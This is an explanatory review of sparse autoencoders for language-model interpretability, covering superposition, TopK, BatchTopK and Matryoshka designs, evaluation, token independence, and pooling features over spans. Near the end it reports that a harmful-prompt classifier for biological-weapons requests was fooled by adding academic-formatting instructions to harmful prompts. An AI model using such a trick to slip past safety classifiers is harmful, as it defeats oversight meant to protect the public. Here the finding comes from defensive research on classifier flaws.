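# Sparse Dictionary Features for Spans and Whole Sequences in Language Models

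## What a sparse autoencoder does with a single token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal state of a language model into parts, called features, that a person can understand. One feature might stand for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for legal language, another for the word "the" in a physics text. Since 2023, SAEs have become a core tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A standard SAE handles text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A topic, tone or plan lasts much longer than one token, so researchers have proposed several ways to find features that cover phrases, conversation turns or whole sequences, all of which build on the token-level SAE.

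### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. (Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model used in much of this research, has 26.) At each layer, the model has one vector for every token position, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the activation. SAE researchers most often take activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes this stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

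In each layer, attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The activation at position *t* therefore depends on every token up to and including *t*, and on none after it, so an SAE that reads a single activation still has access to the preceding context. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw this in a one-layer model. Their SAE learned hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics.

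### Why there are more features than dimensions

A single number in the vector usually has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations and stores more directions than the space has dimensions.

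A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these directions to store more than *n* features, but the features then interfere. When one is on, others whose directions are not exactly at right angles to it appear slightly on too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this trade-off by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were on most of the time. It kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time, because rare features are seldom on together and so interfere less often.

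Rarity also makes it possible to undo the packing. In general, a shorter list of numbers doesn't uniquely determine thousands of feature strengths, but it often does if nearly all the strengths are zero. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this problem in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, where they accounted for the response patterns of certain cells in the visual cortex as a strategy for describing natural images with as little activity as possible. Their code was overcomplete, meaning that it had more elements than the input had dimensions, and it used only the elements needed for each image. An SAE applies the same idea to activations instead of image patches. Bricken and colleagues preferred SAEs to the stronger, iterative algorithms in the sparse coding literature partly because SAEs scale to billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm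 might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a detector for one feature, the $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The resulting list $f(x)$ is the code. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, which are the columns $d_i$ of a second matrix:

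$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts both matrices to make this loss small over a set $X$ of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes the total strength of the code, which pushes most strengths to zero. Training uses no labels, so any meaning the features have comes from learning to rebuild activations from few parts.

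Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained SAEs of this type on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstructions recovered at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of that dictionary's features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

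The penalty on strength shrinks every feature, including those that should be strong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed this penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just reconstruction error, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing *k*.

### A dictionary of three features

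This example uses activations with only two numbers, a dictionary of three features and a budget of one. Feature 1 means "legal text" and has the direction (1, 0). Feature 2 means "the word *the*" and has the direction (0, 1). Feature 3 means "*the* in legal text" and has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which lies between the other two. To keep the arithmetic short, the detectors equal the directions and the offsets are zero, so we get a feature's strength by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The first three tokens below come from a lease, and the last comes from a recipe.

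| Token | Activation | Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Kept | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" (lease) | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | feature 3 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| "tenant" (lease) | (3, 0) | 3, 0, 1.8 | feature 1 | (3, 0) | 0 |
| "shall" (lease) | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | feature 1 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| "the" (recipe) | (0, 4) | 0, 4, 3.2 | feature 2 | (0, 4) | 0 |

The reconstruction is nearly perfect, but feature 1, the legal-text feature, is on for "tenant" and "shall" and off for "the", even though all three lease activations contain the same amount of "legal" (3). On "the", the more specific feature 3 represents the legal component instead. Researchers call this absorption, where a general feature stays off in cases that a specialised one can cover with fewer active features.

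### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

Most of the methods for longer spans start from one or both of two refinements. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced one of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of features per batch instead of per token. For a batch of *n* tokens, it keeps the *n* × *k* largest strengths, wherever they fall. In the lease example, four tokens share four slots, so one token could take two and another none. On real text, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. The marker at the start of a text, whose activation holds little information, used very few. With the average fixed at 32 features per token, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models that Bussmann and colleagues tried.

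If the budget still depended on the rest of the batch after training, a token's code would change with the other tokens in the batch. A fixed threshold therefore replaces the budget, and any feature with a strength above it stays on. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by taking the smallest strength kept in each batch and averaging it over many batches.

Matryoshka SAEs go after absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put several dictionaries inside one another, like the Russian dolls. On Gemma 2 2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. Each inner dictionary has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it, and the loss adds up the errors at every size:

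$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features only. (A small extra term, which revives dead features, is left out here.)

The lease example shows why this helps. Suppose the inner dictionary holds features 1 and 2, and the outer one holds all three. If the code for "the" uses only feature 3, the outer error is 0, but the inner dictionary has no active features and its error is 25. If the code uses only feature 2, at strength 4, the error is 9 for each dictionary. The total is then 18 instead of 25, so the general feature is now the better choice. If the code can use two features, features 1 and 2 together bring both errors to zero, and "legal text" stays active for "the".

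On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features active per token, the absorption score was 0.05 for the Matryoshka autoencoder, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka autoencoder was slightly less accurate (it explained 70% of variance, against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. The inner features are general, but they do not necessarily stay active over many tokens. For example, an inner dictionary has a feature for "the" because the word is common, even though it lasts only one token.

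### How researchers judge a dictionary

The **number of active features**, which papers write as L0, is the average number of nonzero strengths per token. Comparing how well two autoencoders reconstruct their inputs is fair only if their L0 is similar, because more active features make reconstruction easier.

**Normalised squared error and variance explained.** Raw error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation. Variance explained is one minus that ratio. In the lease example, the average activation is (2.25, 2.25), the baseline's total squared error is 19.5 and the SAE's is 1. The normalised error is about 0.05, so the dictionary explains about 95% of the variance even though the legal feature has a hole. Gao and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a budget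 of one could rebuild every activation perfectly and have no interesting structure. Some papers also feed the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts the next token.

**Explanation score.** A language model reads passages on which a feature fires, writes a short description of the feature, and uses it to predict where the feature fires in other text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses the correlation between predicted and actual firing strengths as the score. A feature for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of correct yes-or-no predictions instead, so scores from the two schemes are not comparable. Under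 either scheme, features tied to one word are the easiest to describe. Bricken and colleagues got a higher median score from a model with random weights than from their trained one, because the random model yielded many features that fired on a single token. The score is therefore biased against features meant to follow a theme across many different words.

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a label, such as the language or sentiment of a text, from a code. If a probe restricted to one feature does well, the dictionary has a feature close to that concept. Many of these labels describe whole texts, so the standard test already averages each feature over the tokens, a step known as pooling, before applying the probe.

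**Steering.** The measures so far describe when a feature fires. To test whether the model uses the feature, researchers change it and watch the output. They may add or subtract the feature's direction in the activations while the model writes. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that fired on apostrophes, the model's prediction of "s" as the next token fell the most. Templeton and colleagues report that changing features as abstract as deception and sycophancy changed the output of Claude 3 Sonnet.

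It is unclear how far to trust these numbers. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks. Chanin (2026) then audited the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Two of its measures, which test how cleanly one can delete a concept, got worse the longer an SAE trained, and Chanin advises against using them. These are also two of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs had looked best. Probing across 113 datasets was the most dependable measure, but even it had difficulty distinguishing close variants of one design, and no measure distinguished SAEs as cleanly as squared error. Small gains on a single benchmark run, including those for the newer methods, deserve some suspicion.

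### Nothing links one token to the next

The loss is an average over separate activations. Each term contains one $x$ and its own reconstruction, and no term compares the code at position *t* with the code at *t* + 1.

The training data reinforce this. Bricken and colleagues drew 250 tokens from each text and shuffled them so that every batch mixed many sources. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in buckets of about a million, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same practice, with a buffer of the same size, as a way to prevent unstable training. As a result, a token's neighbours in the text are usually in other batches. BatchTopK does make the tokens in a batch compete for slots, but they mostly come from different documents, and the fixed threshold removes the competition after training. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives that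 the objective treats the codes of different tokens as independent draws.

The loss does not depend on the order of the lease's tokens. In "the tenant shall pay the landlord", the legal-text feature can turn off at each "the" and back on at the next noun, and the loss does not penalize the switching.

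## How encoding tokens separately breaks up lasting concepts

In the lease example, the word "the" was enough to switch off the legal-text feature, and real documents are full of such words. Many facts about a document, such as that it is in English, hold from beginning to end. A token-level SAE still encodes these facts again at every position, which adds to the number of active features each time.

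### One fact, hundreds of payments

For an SAE with a penalty on strength, a little algebra shows when the feature switches off. Suppose the activation at some token has a component of size $c$ along the "English" direction, and the other active features account for none of it. Turning the feature on at strength $f$ leaves an error of $(c-f)^2$ and costs $\lambda f$. The total is smallest at

$$f = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

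With $\lambda = 2$, a component of 3 gets a strength of 2, and a component of 0.9 gets zero. The text is still English at the second token, but the language model represents the language more weakly there, so a nonzero strength would add more penalty than it reduces the error. At a strength of 2, the penalty for encoding that the text is English is 4 per token, or 2,000 over 500 tokens.

In a TopK SAE, the language feature can drop out wherever a word activates many stronger features. Someone who inspects the feature then sees that the texts it fires on share an obvious theme, but that it turns on and off seemingly arbitrarily within each text. A label such as "English text" hides this pattern because it describes the texts but not the positions where the feature fires.

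Much of the information encoded at each token is redundant. If one token is in the middle of a long English passage, the next is almost certainly in English too. An encoder with access to earlier positions might therefore activate an "English" feature once, where the language first becomes clear, and leave it off until the language changes. The decoder would also have access to earlier positions and would treat the feature as still active. Features would then record changes, leaving most of the active features allowed at each token available for new information. However, an autoencoder with this much freedom could carry out complicated computations across positions, giving researchers a second opaque model to interpret.

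Later layers of the language model can read a single activation directly, which is an argument for encoding each position separately. But they can also read earlier positions through attention, so they can use context to resolve an activation that is ambiguous on its own.

### The loss as a prior

*Priors in Time* makes a related complaint in the language of probability, building on Olshausen and Field's reading of sparse coding. Suppose each activation is its reconstruction plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Finding the most probable codes for a text of $T$ tokens then means minimising, up to constants,

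$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - D z_t\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{R}(z_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the code at token *t*, $D$ is the decoder matrix and $\mathcal{R}$ is the sparsity penalty. This is the SAE loss again, but the right-hand sum is now the negative logarithm of a prior, the probability of the codes before any activation comes in. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the prior is

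$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z_t)\big)$$

Under a prior of this form, the code at one token carries no information about the code at the next. Every factor is the same function, so the prior is the same at every position.

For a TopK SAE, the prior amounts to drawing *k* features from the whole dictionary at every token, with all combinations equally likely. Under this prior, a text that alternates between "English" and "Chinese" at every word is as probable as one that stays in English. For BatchTopK, the number of active features at each token also varies randomly, averaging *k*. The proof for BatchTopK assumes that the batch is one complete text, whereas real training batches mix different texts.

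The number of active features therefore has the same distribution at every token position. Under the prior, the expected number is the same at the fifth token, where the model has almost no information about the text, as at the five-hundredth.

### When the budget is smaller than the local dimension

The original version of *Priors in Time* from November 2025 contains a second result, about *k*, the number of features an SAE can use for each activation. It treats the activations as points on a curved surface. The local dimension at a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the surface. Reconstructions from a fixed set of *k* features span at most *k* dimensions. If the local dimension is greater than *k*, no single set of features can accurately reconstruct all the activations near that point. An SAE with low error must therefore use different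 sets for some points that lie close together, which the paper calls support switching.

The dictionary from the lease example shows this on a small scale. Its activations have two dimensions and its budget is one. For the activation (3, 1.4), the strengths of "legal text" and "*the* in legal text" are 3 and 2.92, so the SAE keeps "legal text". For (3, 1.6), they are 3 and 3.08, so it keeps "*the* in legal text". The two activations are almost identical, but their codes share no features. With a budget of two, "legal text" and "the word *the*" could together cover the whole plane, so the SAE wouldn't need to switch.

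The result guarantees a switch somewhere nearby in activation space, but doesn't establish how often switches occur. A lasting concept therefore breaks up only if the activations of successive tokens cross one of these boundaries. Even then, an SAE that tolerates some error can keep the same features on. The version of *Priors in Time* published at ICLR 2026 keeps the independence result but omits this one.

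### How activations change over a text

The prior would do little harm if activations were independent from token to token. *Priors in Time* tests whether they are, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model from Meta. The test text comes from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

**Intrinsic dimension.** The researchers first estimated how many directions the activations use at each position. They took the activations at the same position in many different texts, scaled each to length one, and averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs. The estimate is the reciprocal of this average. If the activations spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average is 1/100 and the estimate is 100. The estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

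*Priors in Time* concludes that later activations need more concepts to explain them, which conflicts with a fixed budget. The measurement is only indirect support for this, because it counts the directions in use across many texts, while the budget limits the features in use for one activation. A hundred documents on a hundred subjects could take up a hundred directions, even if each document needed only one subject feature. The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret. In the ICLR version of the paper, one plot for Gemma 2 2B on web text has an axis running from 90 to 120, while the axis on another plot of the same statistic runs from 6 to 10. The estimate's growth with position is more informative than its size, but it does not show that the local dimension exceeds a typical budget.

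**Correlation with recent tokens.** The second measurement is the cosine similarity between a token's activation and those from 5 to 20 tokens earlier. Both models show clear correlations, and their pattern depends on the position in the text. A prior that treats every position alike therefore misses both the correlation between nearby activations and how it changes through the text.

**Variance explained by context.** The third measures how much of an activation can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, this sum explains up to 80% of the variance. Some of that is expected by chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance on average (500/2,304). The weights also depend on the activation being rebuilt, so the figure measures its overlap with earlier activations, not how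 well they predict it. Still, 80% is far above 22%, and it means that most of the variation in an activation lies along directions already present earlier in the text.

### Does a single feature's signal last?

Correlations between whole activations cannot show which concepts last, because different features could produce the same overall correlation in two texts. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore looked at one feature at a time. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, neither of which links tokens, on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model. Each SAE had 16,384 features and a budget of 20 active features per token.

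Their measure starts from the projection $p_j^{(t)} = d_j \cdot x_t$, the amount of the activation at token *t* that lies along the direction of feature *j*. The persistence index compares the projection $\tau$ tokens after the feature fires with the projection at the moment it fires, after subtracting the feature's average projection from both:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}$$

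Suppose a feature's average projection is 0.2. When the feature fires, the projection averages 1.2, and ten tokens later it averages 0.7. Then $R(10) = (0.7 - 0.2)/(1.2 - 0.2) = 0.5$, so half of the rise remains after ten tokens. A value of 1 means the projection has not faded, and 0 means it has returned to its overall average.

The index depends on the activation, not on whether the feature fires again. In the lease example, the projection onto "legal text" is 3 at every lease token, including "the", where the SAE leaves the feature off. The index would therefore be 1 throughout the lease, even though the feature switches on and off in the code. A high value shows that a lasting signal is available to the SAE, but not whether the code includes it.

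Signals might last only because neighbouring words belong to the same sentence. To separate this effect from that of the document, Luo and colleagues built a control text from sentences in different Pile documents, with no two consecutive sentences from the same source. This kept each sentence coherent but removed the connections between sentences. The persistence index fell more slowly in natural documents than in the shuffled ones, for both models and both kinds of SAE, so part of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. The rate of decay also differed widely between features.

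Feature directions overlap. After a feature for contracts fires, a related feature for courts can keep the projection onto the "contracts" direction high, because the two directions are not at right angles. The index measures how long the signal along a direction lasts, and that signal may outlast any one concept.

A second experiment asks whether the code misses some of this signal. Luo and colleagues took the ordinary reconstruction at token *t* and added a contribution from the features that had fired $\tau$ tokens earlier:

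$$\hat{x}_{\text{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + \sum_j w_{\tau,j}\, f_j^{(t-\tau)}\, d_j$$

Here $w_{\tau,j}$ is a weight fitted separately for each feature and lag. The score is the share of the SAE's remaining squared error that the correction removes on new text. For example, if the error falls from 100 to 95, the score is 0.05.

Past features reduced the error, though less so as the lag grew. The benefit vanished when the past features came from shuffled documents while the activations to be reconstructed stayed the same, so it depends on the true context. At a lag of one token, most of the fitted weights were positive. The SAE's errors therefore tend to contain leftover signal along the directions of features that fired just before, as expected if the SAE had turned those features off too soon or set them too low. This is more direct evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations between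 activations, because the errors are what the SAE's code leaves out. Luo and colleagues then built an SAE in which each feature has its own memory.

### Holes in the picture

Vision models have the same problem in two dimensions. They cut an image into square patches and compute an activation for each, and researchers train SAEs on these activations one patch at a time. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting features, such as those for grass or a staircase, often have holes inside the area they should cover, with different features activating on neighbouring patches of the same object.

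They first checked that activations in DINOv2, a widely used vision model, depend on position. A patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. This control is stricter than comparing different images, since patches from one image share a subject wherever they are. Nearby patches also remained more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

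To fix this, Mencattini and colleagues split each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. During training, the loss penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches, while the local part represents edges and small objects. On synthetic data, where the true concepts are known, the method recovered them better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. This test favours the method because the synthetic images were designed to contain smooth regions and local details. On DINOv2, the features also matched real concepts better for all four kinds of SAE they tried, but reconstruction was somewhat worse, mostly in fine detail.

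The parallel between images and text is imperfect. Objects in an image have visible outlines, whereas a topic in a text can lapse for a sentence and come back. An image patch also has neighbours on every side, while an activation in a language model reflects only the tokens before it.

### Does the loss really forbid stable codes?

The loss can be described as having an independent prior for each token, but no term in it prevents a feature from turning on for neighbouring tokens. Any loss that averages over separate examples has the same form, and most such losses work well on related examples. Suppose someone estimates each day's temperature from that day's thermometer reading, with the same independent prior for every day. The estimates will still rise and fall smoothly over the year, because the readings do. Activations likewise already carry context, so if two neighbouring activations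 both contain a strong "English" component, the encoder can turn the feature on for both.

This objection is correct but limited. The independence prior describes the loss and does not imply that the codes will be independent. The derivation in *Priors in Time* leaves the encoder out of the prior, but the encoder passes context from the activation to the code. The constant-sparsity result also does not mean that the number of active features stays fixed in practice, except in a TopK SAE. Other designs can use more features at later positions if the activations there require them.

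The prior matters when several codes fit an activation about equally well. For "the" in the lease, two codes rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly. One uses "*the* in legal text" at strength 5. The other uses "legal text" at 3 and "the word *the*" at 4. The penalty on strength is $5\lambda$ for the first code and $7\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the first, which drops "legal text". The sparsity penalty causes this preference, and because tokens are treated independently, no other term counteracts it.

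A loss term that links the tokens could counteract this. Suppose the loss also adds $\mu$ each time a feature turns on or off, and that "the" stands between two words for which only "legal text" is on. In the first code, "legal text" turns off and on again, and "*the* in legal text" turns on and off, so the total penalty is $5\lambda + 4\mu$. In the second, only "the word *the*" turns on and off, so the total is $7\lambda + 2\mu$. The second code now has the lower penalty whenever $\mu$ is greater than $\lambda$.

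Mencattini and colleagues prove that the standard loss does not depend on the order of image patches either, so it does not favour coherent explanations over scattered ones. They accept that each activation already carries context, but argue that the loss does nothing to coordinate the choice of features from one patch to the next. They also attribute fragmentation to a second cause, which is that at a fixed budget, the dictionary with the best reconstruction may consist of features that each mix several unrelated concepts. Pieces of a concept may then reconstruct better than the whole. Linking neighbouring patches would not necessarily fix this.

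*Priors in Time* measured how much lasting information ordinary SAE codes keep. It split Gemma 2 2B's activations on short children's stories into a slow part and a fast part with about equal energy. The slow part contains patterns that take roughly 20 tokens or more to repeat. The paper then compared the similarities between tokens in each part with those in the SAE codes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, three standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. The codes keep some of the slow information, as the objection predicts, but they follow the fast part more closely. When tokens were grouped by their codes, the groups also mostly reflected which word each token was, and they mixed tokens from different events in the story.

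The figures above come from the middle of the model, and the share of the signal that context predicts may differ at other layers. About 81% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, a method that separates what the context predicts from what is new put less of the signal in the predictable part. *Priors in Time* suggests that deeper layers discard context they no longer need for predicting the next token. If so, token-level SAEs may suit those layers better than earlier ones.

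## Pooling ordinary features over a span

Even a feature that switches on and off within a lease is active on many of its tokens. The easiest way to describe the whole lease is therefore to encode each token separately with an existing token-level SAE and then combine the codes. This requires no new dictionary and works with any published SAE.

### Five pooling rules

Each rule turns a feature's strengths at the $T$ tokens of a span, $f_j^{(1)}, \dots, f_j^{(T)}$, into one number. In the lease example, the SAE's "legal text" feature had strengths of 0, 3 and 3 on "the", "tenant" and "shall".

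| Rule | Pooled value | "Legal text" in the lease | Effect of a longer span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | $f_j^{(T)}$ | 3 | None directly |
| Maximum | $\max_t f_j^{(t)}$ | 3 | Can only rise |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t f_j^{(t)}$ | 2 | Lasting features hold their value, brief ones fade |
| Sum | $\sum_t f_j^{(t)}$ | 6 | Grows with every firing |
| Fired at all | 1 if any strength is above 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | Can only switch on |

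Last-token pooling can work because attention carries information from the whole span to its final position. It misses any information that doesn't reach that position, and it depends on how the text ends. If the lease span had ended on "the", the pooled value of "legal text" would be 0. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that fired mostly on punctuation separated the two groups fairly well, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Last-token features can also reflect the length of the text. Another feature, labelled as mathematical and programming notation, did almost perfectly on several news-topic tasks because it tracked length.

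Maximum pooling suits brief, strong signals, such as one threat in a long message. It does not record how long a feature stayed active, and a single false firing can raise the pooled value. The fired-at-all rule also discards strength, so a faint firing counts as much as a strong one. Both rules become less informative as spans get longer. If a feature fires by mistake on 1% of tokens, independently each time, it will do so at least once in about 10% of ten-token spans and 95% of 300-token spans.

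A feature's mean activation over a span depends on both how strongly it fires and how much of the span it covers. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, point out that a steady feature and one that spikes occasionally can therefore have the same mean. For example, a feature that fires at 0.6 on each of ten tokens has the same mean as one that fires at 6 on a single token and 0 on the other nine.

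The sum is the mean multiplied by the length of the span. Within one text, it ranks features in the same order as the mean, but longer texts tend to have higher sums for every feature. For document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) found that the sum worked slightly but consistently better than the maximum, probably because repeated weak firings add up to useful evidence. *CASPER* (2025), a search system for scientific papers that does not use SAE features, takes the maximum for single words and the sum for research concepts, since a concept that matters to a paper usually recurs throughout it.

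No pooling rule is best in every setting. On 35 classification tasks with texts cut to 128 tokens, *AbsTopK* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the maximum. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared SAE features of Gemma 3 27B across languages, scripts and rewordings. The maximum saturated near 1.0, the mean varied erratically between layers, and only the last token cleanly separated the conditions from their baselines. The best rule also varied when *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) pooled raw activations instead of SAE features. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content.

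### Encoding first or averaging first

All five rules combine codes that the SAE has already made sparse. One could instead average the activations and then encode that average once, but this can give the opposite answer.

In a simple example, a span has ten tokens and an SAE allows one active feature per input. A topic feature has strength 0.6 on every token, and each token also has its own word feature at strength 2.0. The feature directions are all at right angles to each other, and the offsets are zero.

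| Procedure | Topic | Each word feature | What the SAE keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each token | 0.6 | 2.0 on its own token | The word, ten times |
| Average, then encode | 0.6 | 2.0/10 = 0.2 | The topic |

If the SAE encodes before pooling, the topic is absent from all ten codes, so its pooled value is 0 under every pooling rule. The topic ranks first when averaging comes before encoding.

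The order of averaging and encoding matters because the encoder drops weaker features. It would make no difference with a purely linear encoder. Averaging the codes doesn't cancel the errors, because each token's reconstruction leaves out the same 0.6 of topic.

Averaging first weakens the words but does not strengthen the topic, so it helps only when features compete for a limited number of places. In an SAE with a fixed threshold of 1, the topic would stay off either way. An average is also an unusual input for an SAE trained on single tokens. In this example, the averaged vector has length 0.87, while each original activation has length 2.09. An average mixes the content of many tokens, which may be why *PoolBench* (2026) found that codes for averages tended to be less sparse than codes for single positions. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids the mismatch by training new SAEs on the averages.

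Encoding each token before pooling works better for brief signals. A signal of 3.0 on one token in a span of 300 averages to 3.0/300 = 0.01, far below the lasting topic's 0.6. A token-level SAE has a good chance of keeping the signal at 3.0, and maximum pooling then preserves it. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) describes the same loss for linear classifiers, where averaging lowers the signal-to-noise ratio when only a few tokens carry the signal.

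Suppose each token has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 300 tokens reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{300}$, or about 0.06. The brief signal falls from 3 times the noise to 0.17 times, while the topic rises from 0.6 times to about 10 times. Noise in neighbouring activations is probably not fully independent, so the real gain for a topic would be smaller.

Averaging also removes differences between tokens that a model may need. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) replaced activations in a robot-control model with SAE reconstructions. The robot succeeded in 314 of 480 trials with token-level SAEs, but in 13 with SAEs that encoded the average. In one test on each of three other models, the researchers kept the original activations and only added the SAE's edit to them. Success with averaging then rose from at most 3.3% to at least 73%.

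### Pooled features as classifiers

If pooled features capture something about a whole text, a classifier should be able to use them. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) reports preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. The researchers trained classifiers on SAE features and on raw activations, using either the last token or maximum pooling. Maximum-pooled features did best on synthetic prompts, but the last token did better on prompts written by people. The researchers suspected overfitting, because maximum pooling gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

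The features were useful for finding flaws in the training data. One feature that fired on instructions for academic formatting counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. When the researchers added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, almost all of them were then classified as harmless. This worked on both kinds of classifier, but the researchers discovered it by looking at the features.

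Kantamneni and colleagues argued that the comparison with raw activations was unfair because the Anthropic team had pooled the activations by taking the maximum of each coordinate separately. A concept is usually a direction across many coordinates, so this pooling can destroy it. For example, pooling (3, −3) and (−3, 3) gives (3, 3), which is at right angles to both.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, a probe that learns its own pooling rule from the labels. It has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$, and gives a text the score

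$$s = \sum_{t} a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{u} e^{x_u \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ measures the property at each token, and $q$ determines how much each token counts. If $q$ is zero, all tokens count equally and the score is a mean. If $x_t \cdot q$ is much larger at one token than elsewhere, the score is close to the value at that token. In the 300-token example, if $x_t \cdot q$ is 10 at the token with the signal and 0 at the others, that token gets 98.7% of the weight, and the signal contributes 2.96 to the score instead of 0.01 with a mean.

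Their main experiment used only the last token, on 113 datasets with Gemma 2 9B. Adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods slightly lowered the average result. They then tried pooling on a random selection of the datasets:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum pooling | Last token or attention pooling | 8.7% |

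Pooling helped the SAE probes, but more than half of the improved win rate disappeared once the baseline could pool too. The paper describes selecting 60 datasets, but its full table lists 46. Out of 46, the reported percentages correspond to 1 win without pooling, 9 with pooling, and 4 when the baseline also pools, so the remaining advantage rests on very few datasets.

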